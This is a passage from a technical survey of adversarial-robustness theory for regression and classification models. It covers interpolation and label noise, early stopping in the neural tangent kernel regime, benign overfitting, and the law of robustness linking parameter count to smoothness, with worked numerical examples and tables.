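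Adversarial training favours this solution because the true weights incur a loss of at least ε² per sample, which the network can avoid by memorising the labels instead of learning the linear rule. The network is still robust around its training points, which is the goal of adversarial training, because memorising through many small weights leaves the function nearly flat there.

Making the number of samples per dimension very large while holding p/n fixed separates this effect from the movement of the frontier. The number of units per dimension then also becomes very large, so the frontier reaches its final position, where the lowest adversarial risk at radius 0.1 is 0.62 for every p/n. The table gives the risk of trained networks under the same attack, again with noise variance 0.5. Ordinary training means least squares below p = n and the smallest-norm interpolating solution above it.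 These numbers come from solving the training equations in this limit, and Hassani and Javanmard do not report them.

| Units per sample (p/n) | Ordinary training | Adversarial training at radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 1.01 |
| 1 | infinite | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.27 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.32 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 1.50 |

Adversarial training helps when there are fewer units than samples. At two units per sample it already does harm, and at 100 it fails completely, while ordinary training comes within 0.01 of the best possible risk. Both methods use the same features and data, so surplus units do harm here only when the training objective rewards memorising.

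Without label noise, the risk after adversarial training is 0.20 at two units per sample, 0.72 at ten and 0.98 at a hundred. The risk keeps rising, as it does in the weak-attack curves that Hassani and Javanmard found at 100 and 1,000 samples per dimension. The harm therefore does not depend on fitting noisy labels, since every memorised label here is correct.

Ordinary training still has an advantage when there is less data, though a smaller one. With three samples per dimension and unlimited width, its adversarial risk at radius 0.1 is about 0.82, compared with 1.50 for adversarial training.

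These results describe the exact minimum of the training loss. When the attack radius is tiny, the pull towards memorising is of order ε², so gradient descent could take a very long time to move away from the ordinary solution. This may be why the curves for very weak attacks still look like ordinary double descent, with the lowest risk at extreme width.

### How far the results reach

The theorem covers training without a penalty, although its proof adds a small ridge penalty and then lets it go to zero. In the limit of the last table, a ridge penalty of suitable strength on the output weights would close the gap at every p/n. When there are many samples per dimension, memorising the labels requires a much larger sum of squared output weights than representing the linear rule, so the penalty can prevent memorisation while barely affecting the linear rule. Early stopping might work in a similar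 way, but the theorem does not describe the path training takes to the minimum.

A linear target also puts the surplus units at a disadvantage. The nonlinear part of each unit cannot help predict a linear function, so it only adds noise and helps the network memorise the training data. With a curved target, it could carry useful information. Mehrabi and colleagues use a curved target, but with practically unlimited data, so their results don't show how a larger network performs when trained on a fixed sample.

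The untrained first layer is a bigger departure from practice. If training could change the first-layer directions, two ReLU units, one pointing along β and the other along −β, would be enough to represent the target exactly, because max(z, 0) − max(−z, 0) = z. A random first layer needs many units per dimension to get close. There are guarantees for robust learning when the first layer learns the relevant directions, but they bound the number of samples needed and do not give the exact risk at each width.

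The high-dimensional limit also matters because random training inputs are then about √(2d) apart, so an attack of fixed size cannot move a test input close to a training point with a noisy label. This distance protects the wide interpolating networks in the ordinary-training column. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) considers a fixed input dimension, where the training points get closer together as n grows. For infinitely wide networks whose internal features stay nearly fixed during training, it proves that the adversarial risk of the smallest-norm interpolating solution diverges even with ordinary training, while early stopping achieves the minimax rate.

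That paper relaxes the assumptions of a linear target and of training to the exact minimum, but leaves finite widths, changing features and growing dimension as open problems. The other recent exact results are for linear models. Sabelli follows a linear model through training, and Vilucchio and colleagues give an exact theory for linear classifiers. None of these three works gives the adversarial risk of a network with a trained first layer as a function of its width.

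## Theorems on fitting the training data exactly

A ridge penalty or early stopping can keep an overparameterised model from fitting every training label exactly. If its adversarial risk then falls, the improvement cannot be due to the number of parameters, which has not changed. Several theorems compare exact and inexact fits in this way, and their conclusions depend mostly on the label noise and the distance between training points.

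### Exact fits to correct labels

Label noise is the obvious reason to avoid interpolation, but *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) studies a setting with noiseless labels. The inputs have d independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and the labels are exactly ⟨x, θ₀⟩, where θ₀ has length 1. The learner uses ridge regression on unaltered inputs. The attacker can make only consistent perturbations, which are perpendicular to θ₀ and have Euclidean length at most ε.

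The learner's error has two parts. Let a be the amount by which the estimate falls short of θ₀ along θ₀'s own direction, and let q be the length of the estimate's component perpendicular to θ₀. The standard risk is a² + q². The attacker can exploit only q, and the adversarial risk is

$$R_\varepsilon=a^2+(1+\varepsilon^2)\,q^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\varepsilon\,q\sqrt{a^2+q^2}.$$

A stronger ridge penalty lowers q and raises a. The standard risk gives the two errors equal weight, and without noise it is lowest with no penalty. The adversarial risk puts more weight on q, so some penalty lowers this risk.

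The table gives the risks from the formula above for d/n = 2, which is half a sample per parameter, and ε = 0.4. At this ratio, the smallest-norm interpolating solution is the projection of θ₀ onto a random half of the directions, so a and q are both 0.5. The last row covers a case that Donhauser and colleagues do not consider, in which the interpolating solution is multiplied by 0.75.

| Estimate | a² | q² | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
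|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolating | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.766 |
| Best ridge penalty (λ ≈ 0.2) | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.746 |
| Interpolating, times 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.728 |

The ridge penalty helps by only 0.02. All of the gain comes from shorter weights, since the ridge estimate points very slightly further from θ₀ than the interpolating one does. This is why plain shrinkage does better still.

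Noise makes the benefit of a ridge penalty much larger. When the training labels have noise of variance 0.2, the same formulas give an adversarial risk of 1.13 for the interpolating solution and 0.86 for the best ridge penalty. The interpolating solution also does worse with more parameters per sample. At d/n = 8 without noise, its adversarial risk is 1.09, compared with 1.00 for a model that always predicts zero.

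Donhauser and colleagues find a similar effect in classification, where the learner uses adversarial training with the logistic loss and the attacker may change every coordinate by up to ε. With eight features per sample and ε = 0.1, the adversarial risk kept falling as they strengthened the ridge penalty from near zero, and stopping gradient descent early had a similar benefit. The training attacks pushed about 8% of the training inputs across the true boundary, which could have introduced noise, but the effect remained when the attacks could not cross that boundary.

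Donhauser and colleagues suggest that a near-perfect fit forces the model to maximise its smallest margin, which requires many small weights, whereas a penalised model maximises something closer to the average margin and can keep its weights sparse. Many small weights help a per-coordinate attacker. In an experiment that supports this account, they flipped enough training labels to make a perfect fit impossible, and the unpenalised model's adversarial risk fell. The best ridge penalty still did better at every noise level, so they don't recommend adding wrong labels.

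Donhauser and colleagues also tested early stopping on neural networks, using MNIST images of handwritten digits. To remove ambiguous images, they trained networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden units to tell 1s from 3s, and discarded every image that any of these networks took more than 100 passes through the data to fit. They then trained networks with one hidden layer on 2,000 of the remaining images. These networks were more robust at their best stopping point than at the end of training. The gain is plotted without numerical values, and some noise may remain in the data even after the hard images are discarded.

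### What fitting noise does to the weights

Without label noise, the damage to robustness is limited because the smallest-norm interpolating solution never has a larger norm than the true weights. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) proves that in linear regression with label noise, the damage can grow without limit. The paper studies benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy labels exactly but its error on new inputs still approaches the lowest possible. Under the paper's conditions, the interpolating solution's excess standard risk tends to zero as n grows, while its adversarial risk tends to infinity for any fixed attack radius.

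Benign overfitting needs inputs that vary a lot in a few directions and very little in a great many others. Call the total variance of the weak directions T. The weak parts of any two training inputs are nearly perpendicular, and each has a squared length of about T. The model can therefore absorb the noise in each label separately, by adding a small multiple of that input's own weak part to its weights. Doing this for all n samples gives the weights a squared length of about

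$$\|w\|^2\approx\frac{n\sigma^2}{T},$$

where σ² is the noise variance. A new input has a weak part that is nearly perpendicular to all the others, so the absorbed noise barely affects its prediction. The longer weights still help an attacker.

This illustrative example is not from Hao and Zhang, but it meets the conditions of their theorem. One strong direction has variance 1 and carries the whole signal, with a true weight of 1. A million weak directions share a total variance of 10, the noise variance is 1, and there are 1,000 samples. The excess standard risk is about 0.002. The squared length of the fitted weights is about 100, so an attack of size 0.1, about 3% of an input's length, raises the risk to about 1.1. By comparison, always predicting zero has a risk of 1, and the true weights have an adversarial risk of 0.01. With 10,000 samples and 100 million weak directions sharing the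 same total variance, the standard risk falls to 0.0002 and the adversarial risk rises to about 10.

In the case with 1,000 samples, a ridge penalty of λ = 0.1 lowers the adversarial risk from 1.1 to about 0.05 and raises the standard risk from 0.002 to about 0.01. The penalty does this without removing any of the model's 1,000,001 parameters.

Hao and Zhang's second theorem covers ridge regression when the signal is spread over many directions and both the variances and the true weights decline slowly. For every penalty strength, either the adversarial risk grows without limit, or the standard risk exceeds the interpolating solution's by a factor that grows without limit. The theorem compares rates, so it does not establish their conclusion that the two risks cannot both be small. The interpolating solution's standard risk tends to zero, so a ridge estimate's standard risk can be many times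 larger and still tend to zero, though more slowly, while its adversarial risk stays bounded.

### The extra risk of any interpolating method

Both results concern the smallest-norm solution and its ridge-penalised variants. Peng and Yang instead bound the risk of every method that fits the training data exactly, for a broad regression problem.

The inputs lie in the d-dimensional unit cube with a density that is bounded above and below, and d stays fixed as n grows. The true function has smoothness β. For β up to 1, this means that the function changes by at most a constant times h^β over a distance h, and larger values also restrict its derivatives. If a method need not interpolate, the best achievable adversarial risk is of order

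$$\varepsilon^{2\min(1,\beta)}+n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

The first term arises because the true function varies over the inputs the attacker can reach. The second is the usual error of estimating a function from n noisy samples.

Now suppose that the fitted function must come within a tolerance τ of every training label, where τ = 0 means exact interpolation. Peng and Yang prove that the best achievable risk then has a third term,

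$$\int \mathbb{E}\max_{i:\,\|X_i-x\|\le\varepsilon}\big(|\xi_i|-\tau\big)_+^2\,dx,$$

where ξᵢ is the noise in the label of training point Xᵢ and the subscript plus replaces negative values with zero. With exact interpolation, this is the average over inputs x of the largest squared label noise within the attacker's reach.

The lower bound has a simple proof. If the true function is zero everywhere, an interpolating function must equal the noise ξᵢ at each training point Xᵢ. The attacker knows the function, so it moves x onto whichever training point within reach has the largest noise. The bound holds for any interpolating function, whatever its architecture or training method, because the proof uses only the function's values at the training points.

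The third term is also enough. To show this, Peng and Yang take a good smooth estimate and change it only at the training points, or in tiny neighbourhoods around them, so that it fits the labels. The resulting spikes cover almost none of the input space, so the standard risk stays at its optimal rate, but an attacker can move inputs into them.

More data therefore improves the smooth estimate, but it also puts more training points within reach of each input, and the largest of many noise values is larger than the largest of a few. Peng and Yang call this the "curse of sample size". The table evaluates the third term for two-dimensional inputs when the attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.05, and so can reach 1% of the square. The noise is Gaussian, the risks are in multiples of its variance σ², and the calculation ignores the edges of the square.

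| Training samples | Average number within reach | Extra risk, exact fit | Extra risk, fit within 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.0004 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.7 | 0.004 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 7.7 | 0.04 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 11.9 | 0.30 |

Fitting the data only to within a tolerance removes most of the extra risk, but any fixed tolerance eventually becomes too small as n grows. Peng and Yang show that a tolerance proportional to √(log n) is enough to restore the optimal rate, because the largest of n Gaussian noise values grows at that speed. If the tolerance grows as a smaller power of log n, the extra risk shrinks more slowly than any power of n, unless the attack is extremely weak.

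The effect of an attack of size ε depends on how ε compares with the spacing between training points, which is of order n^(−1/d) for n points in d dimensions. For a close fit and an attack much smaller than this spacing, the extra risk is proportional to nε^d, roughly the chance that any training point is within the attack's reach. Once the attack is as large as the spacing, the risk no longer converges to zero. For still larger attacks, it grows like log(nε^d), and a model that always predicts zero eventually does better.

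### Does the bound apply to images?

Peng and Yang conclude that overparameterised networks that nearly interpolate cannot be robust, whatever their architecture. The theorem supports this only when the attack reaches training points, which attacks usually do not do in high dimensions. For 50,000 points spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, n^(−1/d) is 0.0045 in two dimensions, 0.34 in ten and 0.996 in 3,072, the number of values in a small colour photograph. The usual attack changes each value by 0.03, so the third term would be practically zero on evenly spread data.

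Photographs are not evenly spread, and many may lie close to surfaces of much lower dimension. The bound could then matter, to a degree that depends on how many training images lie within reach of a typical test image. Peng and Yang acknowledge that a higher dimension can protect an interpolating model by leaving more room between points. Their result for networks also requires a very close fit, with a mean squared training error of at most a constant times σ²/n.

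### Simulations and a small dataset

In their simulations, Peng and Yang drew a one-dimensional input uniformly from −2 to 2 and added noise with variance 0.5 to the labels. The table gives the median risk over 100 repetitions for the target function x³ − x and 80 training samples. The first method fits polynomials to nearby points. The next two start from the same fit and move its values at the training points to within 0.91 and 0.3 of the labels, respectively.

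| Method | No attack | Attack radius 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomials | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same, within 0.91 of each label | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Same, within 0.3 of each label | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomials that interpolate | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Label of the nearest training point | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Smallest-norm two-layer network that interpolates | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three rows isolate the effect of interpolation because their methods differ only at 80 points and have identical risks without an attack. The network's result is much less certain, with a standard error of 2.155, and the network already performs badly without an attack.

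The simulations also reproduce the curse of sample size. For the target x + cos(3x) and an attack radius of 0.1, raising n from 80 to 300 lowered the risk of ordinary local polynomials from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the risk of the interpolating version from 1.233 to 2.246.

In a test on real data, Peng and Yang kept the network fixed and varied the length of training. They predicted the fuel economy of cars from weight and horsepower, using 300 training samples and a network with three hidden layers and about 166,000 parameters. Between 30 and 1,000 passes through the data, the standard error rose from 0.595 to 0.681. The error under attack rose from 1.313 to 3.042 when the attacker could change each input by a tenth of its range. The standard error was lowest after 30 passes, and the error under attack after 20. With all seven predictors, the error under attack rose less, as expected from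 the theory for a higher dimension. The number of parameters was the same in every comparison within a setting, so the increases must come from the closer fit or from something else that changes during long training.

### Very wide networks that stop early

To separate interpolation from the number of parameters completely, we can look at a network with unlimited width and vary only how long it trains. The neural tangent kernel makes this possible. It measures how strongly a training step on one input changes the network's output at another:

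$$K(x,x')=\big\langle\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x),\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x')\big\rangle .$$

In an ordinary network, K changes as the parameters change. With suitable random starting weights, an extremely wide network needs only tiny changes in each parameter to fit the data, so K stays almost constant throughout training. Researchers call this the neural tangent kernel regime, or "lazy training". The network then behaves like a linear model with fixed features, and its predictions after training for a time t have a formula. If X stands for the training inputs and Y for their labels,

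$$f_t(x)=K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\big(I-e^{-tK(X,X)/n}\big)\,Y .$$

The matrix K(X, X) has n eigenvectors, which are patterns of values across the training samples. After training for time t, the network has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−tκ/n) of a pattern with eigenvalue κ. At t = 5, it has learned over 99% of a pattern with κ/n = 1 but only 0.5% of one with κ/n = 0.001. Smooth patterns tend to have large eigenvalues, while noise that jumps between neighbouring points lies largely in patterns with small ones. The network therefore learns most of a smooth function before most of the noise, and stopping early has much the same effect as a ridge penalty with λ of about 1/t.

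*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* uses this formula to compare early stopping with full training on unaltered inputs. The true function has smoothness s in the Sobolev sense, which roughly counts how many derivatives it has with a finite average square, and s must exceed d/2. If training stops at a time of order n^((d+1)/(2s+d)), the adversarial risk is of order

$$\varepsilon^{2\min(1,s)}+n^{-2s/(2s+d)},$$

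which is the minimax rate. A finite network reaches it too if it is wide enough.

A learner trained to interpolation no longer achieves the rate. With Gaussian label noise and an attack radius well above the spacing between training points, its adversarial risk is at least a constant times log(nε^d), which grows without limit. The same holds at any finite training time beyond n^(1+6/d). For five input dimensions, 1,000 samples and s = 3, ignoring constants, training should stop at a time of about 43, while harm is proved only beyond about four million. The theorems do not show when between these times robustness starts to deteriorate.

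These results are the clearest theoretical evidence that having many parameters is not enough to cause the harm. The network has far more parameters than samples at both stopping times, and only how closely it fits the training data differs. The results also show that adversarial training is not always necessary for robustness, at least in terms of rates. But the right stopping time depends on the smoothness of the true function, which a user would not know, so they would have to choose the stopping time using held-out data.

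An interpolating network can also have low standard risk but high adversarial risk. Adding a suitable narrow spike to the kernel lets the interpolating solution approach the true function on unaltered inputs as n grows, even in a fixed dimension. Each spike absorbs the noise at one training point and has little effect elsewhere. The paper proves that this solution's adversarial risk still diverges, as Hao and Zhang found in linear regression.

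Experiments with the exact formula used noisy sine curves in one and five dimensions, and data on diabetes patients with ten measurements each. In all three, the risk first fell and then rose with training time, both with and without an attack. It rose drastically in one dimension but levelled off above its minimum in the other two cases, so the divergence in the theorem was visible only in the simplest case. A network with 100,000 hidden units, trained on ten points, developed sharp peaks at the noisy ones. Averaging the finished model's predictions over randomly shifted inputs, after discarding extreme values, kept the risk stable in one dimension but worked poorly on the other two datasets.

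Hao and Zhang also prove a version of their result for two-layer networks in this regime. It covers inputs with more dimensions than there are samples, and networks whose width grows faster than the square of the input dimension. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* objects that their assumptions about the true function effectively turn the network into a linear model.

### Interpolation that does no harm

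Other theorems reach the opposite conclusion for classification. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, prove that adversarially trained linear classifiers can have nearly optimal standard and adversarial risks under moderate attacks, despite overfitting noisy labels. Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, call that claim questionable because the proof does not show that the trained classifier fits the attacked training data. They prove both this fit and the nearly optimal risks for two-layer networks.

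In the data model Wang and colleagues use, each input is a cluster centre, μ or −μ, plus random noise in all d coordinates. The label is the sign of the cluster, but a small share of the labels are wrong. Adversarial training changes the first layer and leaves the output weights fixed. They show that the training loss under attack tends to zero, so the network robustly fits even the wrong labels. Its error on new inputs is still close to the share of wrong labels, an error no classifier could avoid. If the attack is small enough, the error under attack is also close to that share.

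The theorem requires the following:

- The dimension d must be at least a constant times n‖μ‖², and also at least a constant times n² log n, with a further allowance for large attacks.
- The share of wrong labels must be below a fixed constant.
- The training attack must be no larger than ‖μ‖, half the distance between the cluster centres.
- The starting weights and the training steps must be very small, so that the first step largely determines how the network behaves.

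That first step points along the average of yx over the training samples, and a linear classifier with this average as its weights shows how the result can hold. With n = 100, d = 100,000, noise of variance 1 in each coordinate, ‖μ‖ = 20 and ten wrong labels, a training sample's own noise contributes about d/n = 1,000 to its score, in favour of whatever label it has. The cluster contributes about 320 in favour of the true class. A sample with a wrong label therefore scores about 1,000 − 320 = 680 for that label, so the classifier fits it.

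A new input has different noise, so its score is just the cluster's contribution of 320, with a random spread of about 35. The weights have a length of about 35, so an attack of size 5 lowers the score by about 177. Such an attack causes errors on fewer than one new input in 10,000, and it is too weak to change the predictions on mislabelled training inputs. An attack of size 9 would cause errors on about half of new inputs, even though it is less than half of ‖μ‖. This is why the guarantee for new inputs needs a smaller attack than the guarantee for training.

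The training points in this example are about 450 apart, so an attack of size 5 is far too small to reach them. This is the main difference from the fixed-dimension theorems, where harm begins once the attack can reach a noisy training point.

The contrast with Hao and Zhang comes from T/n, the total variance of the weak directions per sample, and not from high dimension, since their inputs can be high-dimensional too. In the regression example T/n was 0.01, and fitting the noise took weights of length 10. In the classification example it is 1,000, and a smallest-norm fit to labels of ±1 could fit the errors with weights of length about 0.03. Such a large T/n would make a regression inaccurate, since the fit would predict only about 0.29 for an average input whose true value is 1, but classification depends only on the sign, which is still correct.

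Label noise also does less damage in classification than in regression, because a wrong class label is wrong by a fixed amount. In regression with Gaussian noise, the largest error among the training labels grows with the sample size, and an attacker who can reach many training points can choose the one with the largest label error.

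## Theorems on the parameters a smooth fit needs

In high dimensions, a model can sometimes fit noisy labels exactly and stay robust. About n parameters are enough to fit n labels, but Bubeck and Sellke (2021) showed in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that a smooth fit needs about n times d, where d is the input dimension. This result is the strongest theoretical argument for very large models.

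### The law of robustness

The inputs are scaled so that their typical length is about 1, and the labels lie between −1 and 1. The noise level σ², assumed positive, is the average variance of a label given its input. A model fits below the noise level when its mean squared training error is at most σ² − η, for some margin η > 0. The true function has a training error of about σ², so a model can get below that level only by fitting some of the noise.

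Let L be the model's Lipschitz constant. With high probability over the sample, every model in the class that fits below the noise level satisfies

$$L\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to constant and logarithmic factors. A model with one parameter per sample must therefore have a slope of order √d somewhere, and keeping L near 1 takes about nd parameters. The bound covers all models in the class at once, so the training method makes no difference.

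The theorem also requires that a small change in the parameters cause only a small change in the function, and that no parameter be larger than some power of n and d. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, a property explained below. For deep networks, the bound weakens by the square root of the depth, unless the product of the layers' norms stays moderate. Training a large network and distilling it into a small one doesn't avoid the bound, because the size of the original network changes the bound only by a logarithmic factor.

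### Isoperimetry

A distribution is isoperimetric if smooth functions are almost constant on almost all of its inputs. Formally, there is a constant c such that every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L satisfies

$$P\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\big)\ \le\ 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\Big).$$

If d = 784 and c = L = 1, the function differs from its mean by 0.1 or more on at most 4% of inputs, and by 0.2 or more on fewer than one in a million. In high dimensions, an input of length 1 typically extends only about 1/√d, or 0.04, in any given direction, so a smooth function varies little over most inputs.

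Gaussian inputs have this property, as do points spread evenly over a sphere or a cube. So do some curved surfaces inside a larger space, in which case d is the dimension of the surface. The law also covers mixtures of isoperimetric clusters, provided there are far fewer clusters than samples.

### Why a small model cannot fit noise smoothly

Suppose the labels are coin tosses, +1 or −1, and someone chooses a function f with Lipschitz constant L before seeing the data. To fit the labels, f must equal +1 on about half the inputs and −1 on the rest. Since f is almost constant, it can take at most one of these values often, and it takes the other with probability at most about exp(−d/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent. About n/2 training inputs have the rarer value as their label, so the chance that f fits all of them is at most about exp(−nd/L²).

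The learner chooses f after seeing the data, so the next step is to count the functions available. If a computer stores each parameter in 32 bits, p parameters give at most N = 2^(32p) functions. The chance that at least one of them fits is at most

$$N\exp\!\Big(-\frac{nd}{L^2}\Big)=\exp\!\Big(\log N-\frac{nd}{L^2}\Big),$$

and log N is about 22p. Unless p is at least of the order of nd/L², the class almost certainly contains no smooth function that fits. For real-valued parameters, Bubeck and Sellke lay a fine grid over the parameter space, and log N is then p times a logarithmic factor.

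The same idea works for partial fits. Write each label as the true value g(xᵢ) plus noise zᵢ, and expand the training error:

$$\frac1n\sum_i (y_i-f(x_i))^2=\frac1n\sum_i z_i^2-\frac2n\sum_i z_i\big(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\big)+\frac1n\sum_i\big(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\big)^2 .$$

The first term is about σ² and the last cannot be negative, so a training error of σ² − η requires the average of zᵢ(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)) to be at least about η/2. In a large sample, the true function g is almost uncorrelated with the noise, so f must be correlated with it. A smooth function fixed in advance is very unlikely to be, and the counting argument applies as before.

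The limit on parameter size is necessary because a single number with enough digits can encode many functions. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter that fits at least three-quarters of up to 2^d/100 random labels, with a Lipschitz constant of order only d^(3/2).

They also show that the law is nearly the best possible. On a high-dimensional sphere, random training points are about √2 apart, so a function can have a separate bump at each point, as high as the label, that fades to zero before the next point. Describing this function takes n(d + 1) numbers, because each bump needs d numbers to record where its training point lies and one for its height. For smaller p, first projecting the inputs onto p/n dimensions gives a steeper function that matches the law's rate.

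### The numbers for MNIST and ImageNet

The MNIST training set has 60,000 images of 784 pixels, so nd is 47 million. Handwritten digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, and Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law still holds with a smaller effective dimension in place of d. They use values between 15 and 150, while two studies they cite estimate it at slightly above 10. The table gives √(nd/p), without the margin, constants or logarithms.

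| Parameters | d = 784 | d = 150 | d = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 | 12 | 3.9 |
| 200,000 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| 3 million | 4.0 | 1.7 | 0.55 |
| 47 million | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

Based on the effective dimensions, a smooth fit would need roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke compare this range with experiments by Madry et al. (2018). In those experiments, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at around 3 million.

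Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative. The experiments measured robust accuracy on test images under attacks on individual pixels, while the law concerns training error and Euclidean distance. MNIST also has few wrong labels, so they treat the couple of percent of test images that good models get wrong as the noise. The jump at 200,000 parameters is below the predicted range, which spans a factor of ten. The prediction therefore matches the experiments only roughly, though better than a prediction of one parameter per sample would.

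The number of parameters needed for ImageNet depends heavily on its effective dimension. The dataset has 14 million images of about 200,000 numbers each. Bubeck and Sellke assume an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below that and estimate that 10 to 100 billion parameters are needed. The robust networks of the time had between 100 million and 1 billion, so they suggested that good robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because networks were too small. But they also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which would make nd only 560 million. They note that such estimates may be too low, because data on a surface of small radius behave as if they had more dimensions.

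The constants are another obstacle to practical use. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves the law again with explicit constants. With 60,000 samples and 95% confidence, this version applies only if the margin η is at least 0.63, on a scale where σ² is at most 1. MNIST has far less label noise than that. Even at that margin, with one parameter per sample, d = 784 and c = 1, the theorem's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is at most about 0.02. Peter did not try to optimise the constants, so a sharper proof could improve them. For now, the law describes how the required number of parameters scales but cannot give a count for a particular dataset.

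### Inputs without isoperimetry

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) assumes only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, under any norm. With the same conditions on the noise and the parameters, it proves that a model fitting below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least order η√(n/p). This bound no longer contains the factor d, so about n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit.

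A simple example, not from the paper, shows that n parameters can suffice. Suppose every input is one of n known unit vectors, all perpendicular to one another. A model can put a bump of radius ½ at each vector. Because these locations are fixed in advance, the model's only parameters are the n heights. Setting each height to the average label observed there removes about 63% of the noise variance from the training error, with a Lipschitz constant of at most 2 in any dimension.

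Wu and colleagues also prove that any function that fits below the noise level, however many parameters it has, has a Lipschitz constant of at least order ηn^(1/d). The bound grows with n because neighbouring training points with different noise get closer together. With 60,000 samples, n^(1/d) is 1.01 in 784 dimensions, 2.1 in 15 and 245 in two. Extra parameters therefore cannot make such a fit smooth in low dimensions, which agrees with the penalty that every interpolating method incurs there.

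For datasets that are very large relative to their dimension, Wu and colleagues suggest using less training data or padding the inputs with extra coordinates. Discarding data makes sense only for a model that will fit the noise regardless, because a learner that stops at the noise level can use the extra samples to estimate the true function better.

### Four weaker sets of assumptions

Peter relaxes the assumptions of the original law one at a time. The rate √(nd/p) still holds in every case, with the losses and restrictions listed here.

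| Assumption relaxed | Result | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-type concentration becomes exponential, as for log-concave distributions | Same rate, with a possible loss of √(log d) for log-concave inputs | p at most about 16n |
| Clusters may concentrate to different degrees | The average of the clusters' constants c replaces the largest | The label distribution depends on the input alone, and very unequal clusters need more samples |
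| The model has K outputs | Same rate for the root of the summed squared Lipschitz constants of the outputs; weaker by √K for the usual constant, unless the noise is independent of the input | All outputs lie in a ball of radius 1 |
| Successive inputs form a Markov chain, in which each depends on the one before | Same rate | p below about n/10,000 |

Peter states the limits on p through a complexity term that is always at least 3.9p, which gives the figures in the table. These limits considerably narrow the first and last results. The first shows that a noise-fitting model with up to 16 parameters per sample must be steep in high dimensions, but it does not cover models with nd parameters. Peter proves that some limit of this kind is unavoidable under exponential concentration. The Markov result covers only models with far fewer parameters than samples, so it does not directly apply to overparameterised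 ones.

### From smoothness to adversarial risk

As with linear models, the root-mean-square error under attack is at most √R + Lε, where R is the standard risk. A small L doesn't make R small, and the bump function is an extreme example. It fits every label smoothly with about nd parameters, but a new input on the sphere is about √2 from every training point and outside all the bumps. The function therefore predicts zero there and is no more accurate than a model that ignores the data.

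A function can have a large Lipschitz constant without having a high adversarial risk, because the constant measures the steepest slope anywhere, while adversarial risk averages over inputs. Bubeck and Sellke point out that an interpolating function can have an exponentially small average squared slope. A small model might break the smoothness limit only in tiny regions that attackers seldom reach.

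How smooth a model needs to be also depends on the true function. If the inputs are Gaussian with length about 1 and the label depends on the input along only one direction, the true function has a slope of order √d. Once p reaches about n, the law no longer forces a model that fits the noise to be steeper than the true function. The requirement of nd parameters matters when the true function is much flatter, for example when the classes form clusters about one unit apart.

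Bubeck and Sellke left the relation between smoothness, training error and robustness on new data as an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, make a start on it for bounded models with squared loss. They apply the inequality above to the training set, and observe that no model's adversarial risk on new data can be below σ². It follows that

$$\text{robust generalization gap}\ \ge\ \sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\sigma^2-\eta}+L\varepsilon\big)^2 .$$

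With σ² = 0.25, a training error of 0.04 and ε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.16 when L = 1 and at least 0.09 when L = 2. A smooth model that has fitted the noise resists attacks on its training points, which makes its training results misleadingly good. The larger guaranteed gap at L = 1 is not a reason to prefer steeper models, since a small gap is not good in itself.

More and colleagues then use the gap to derive a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. For the whole class of smooth functions, they recover a bound of order n^(1/d). For functions with small error, the bound also depends on the attack radius. Neither result gives an upper bound on adversarial risk, so most of the open problem remains unsolved.

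### Stable classifiers

The Lipschitz constant is a poor measure for classifiers, because doubling all of a classifier's scores doubles the constant without changing any prediction. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) instead use class stability S, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. Since S is an average, tiny misclassified regions barely affect it.

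Their theorem assumes isoperimetric inputs and a finite class of classifiers, with p now standing for the logarithm of the number of classifiers and at least equal to n. Let R* be the lowest error rate on new data that any classifier in the class can achieve, and suppose it is positive. Then, with high probability, every classifier whose training error is at most R* − η satisfies

$$S\ \lesssim\ \frac1\eta\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}},$$

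unless S is already as small as order 1/√d. Keeping S near 1 therefore takes about nd parameters. This rate also needs mild conditions on the shape of the input space and of the region assigned to one class. Without them, the bound is of order p/(n√d), which would allow S near 1 with only n√d parameters. For classes with real-valued parameters, von Berg and colleagues prove a similar law for the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant, a quantity that never exceeds S.

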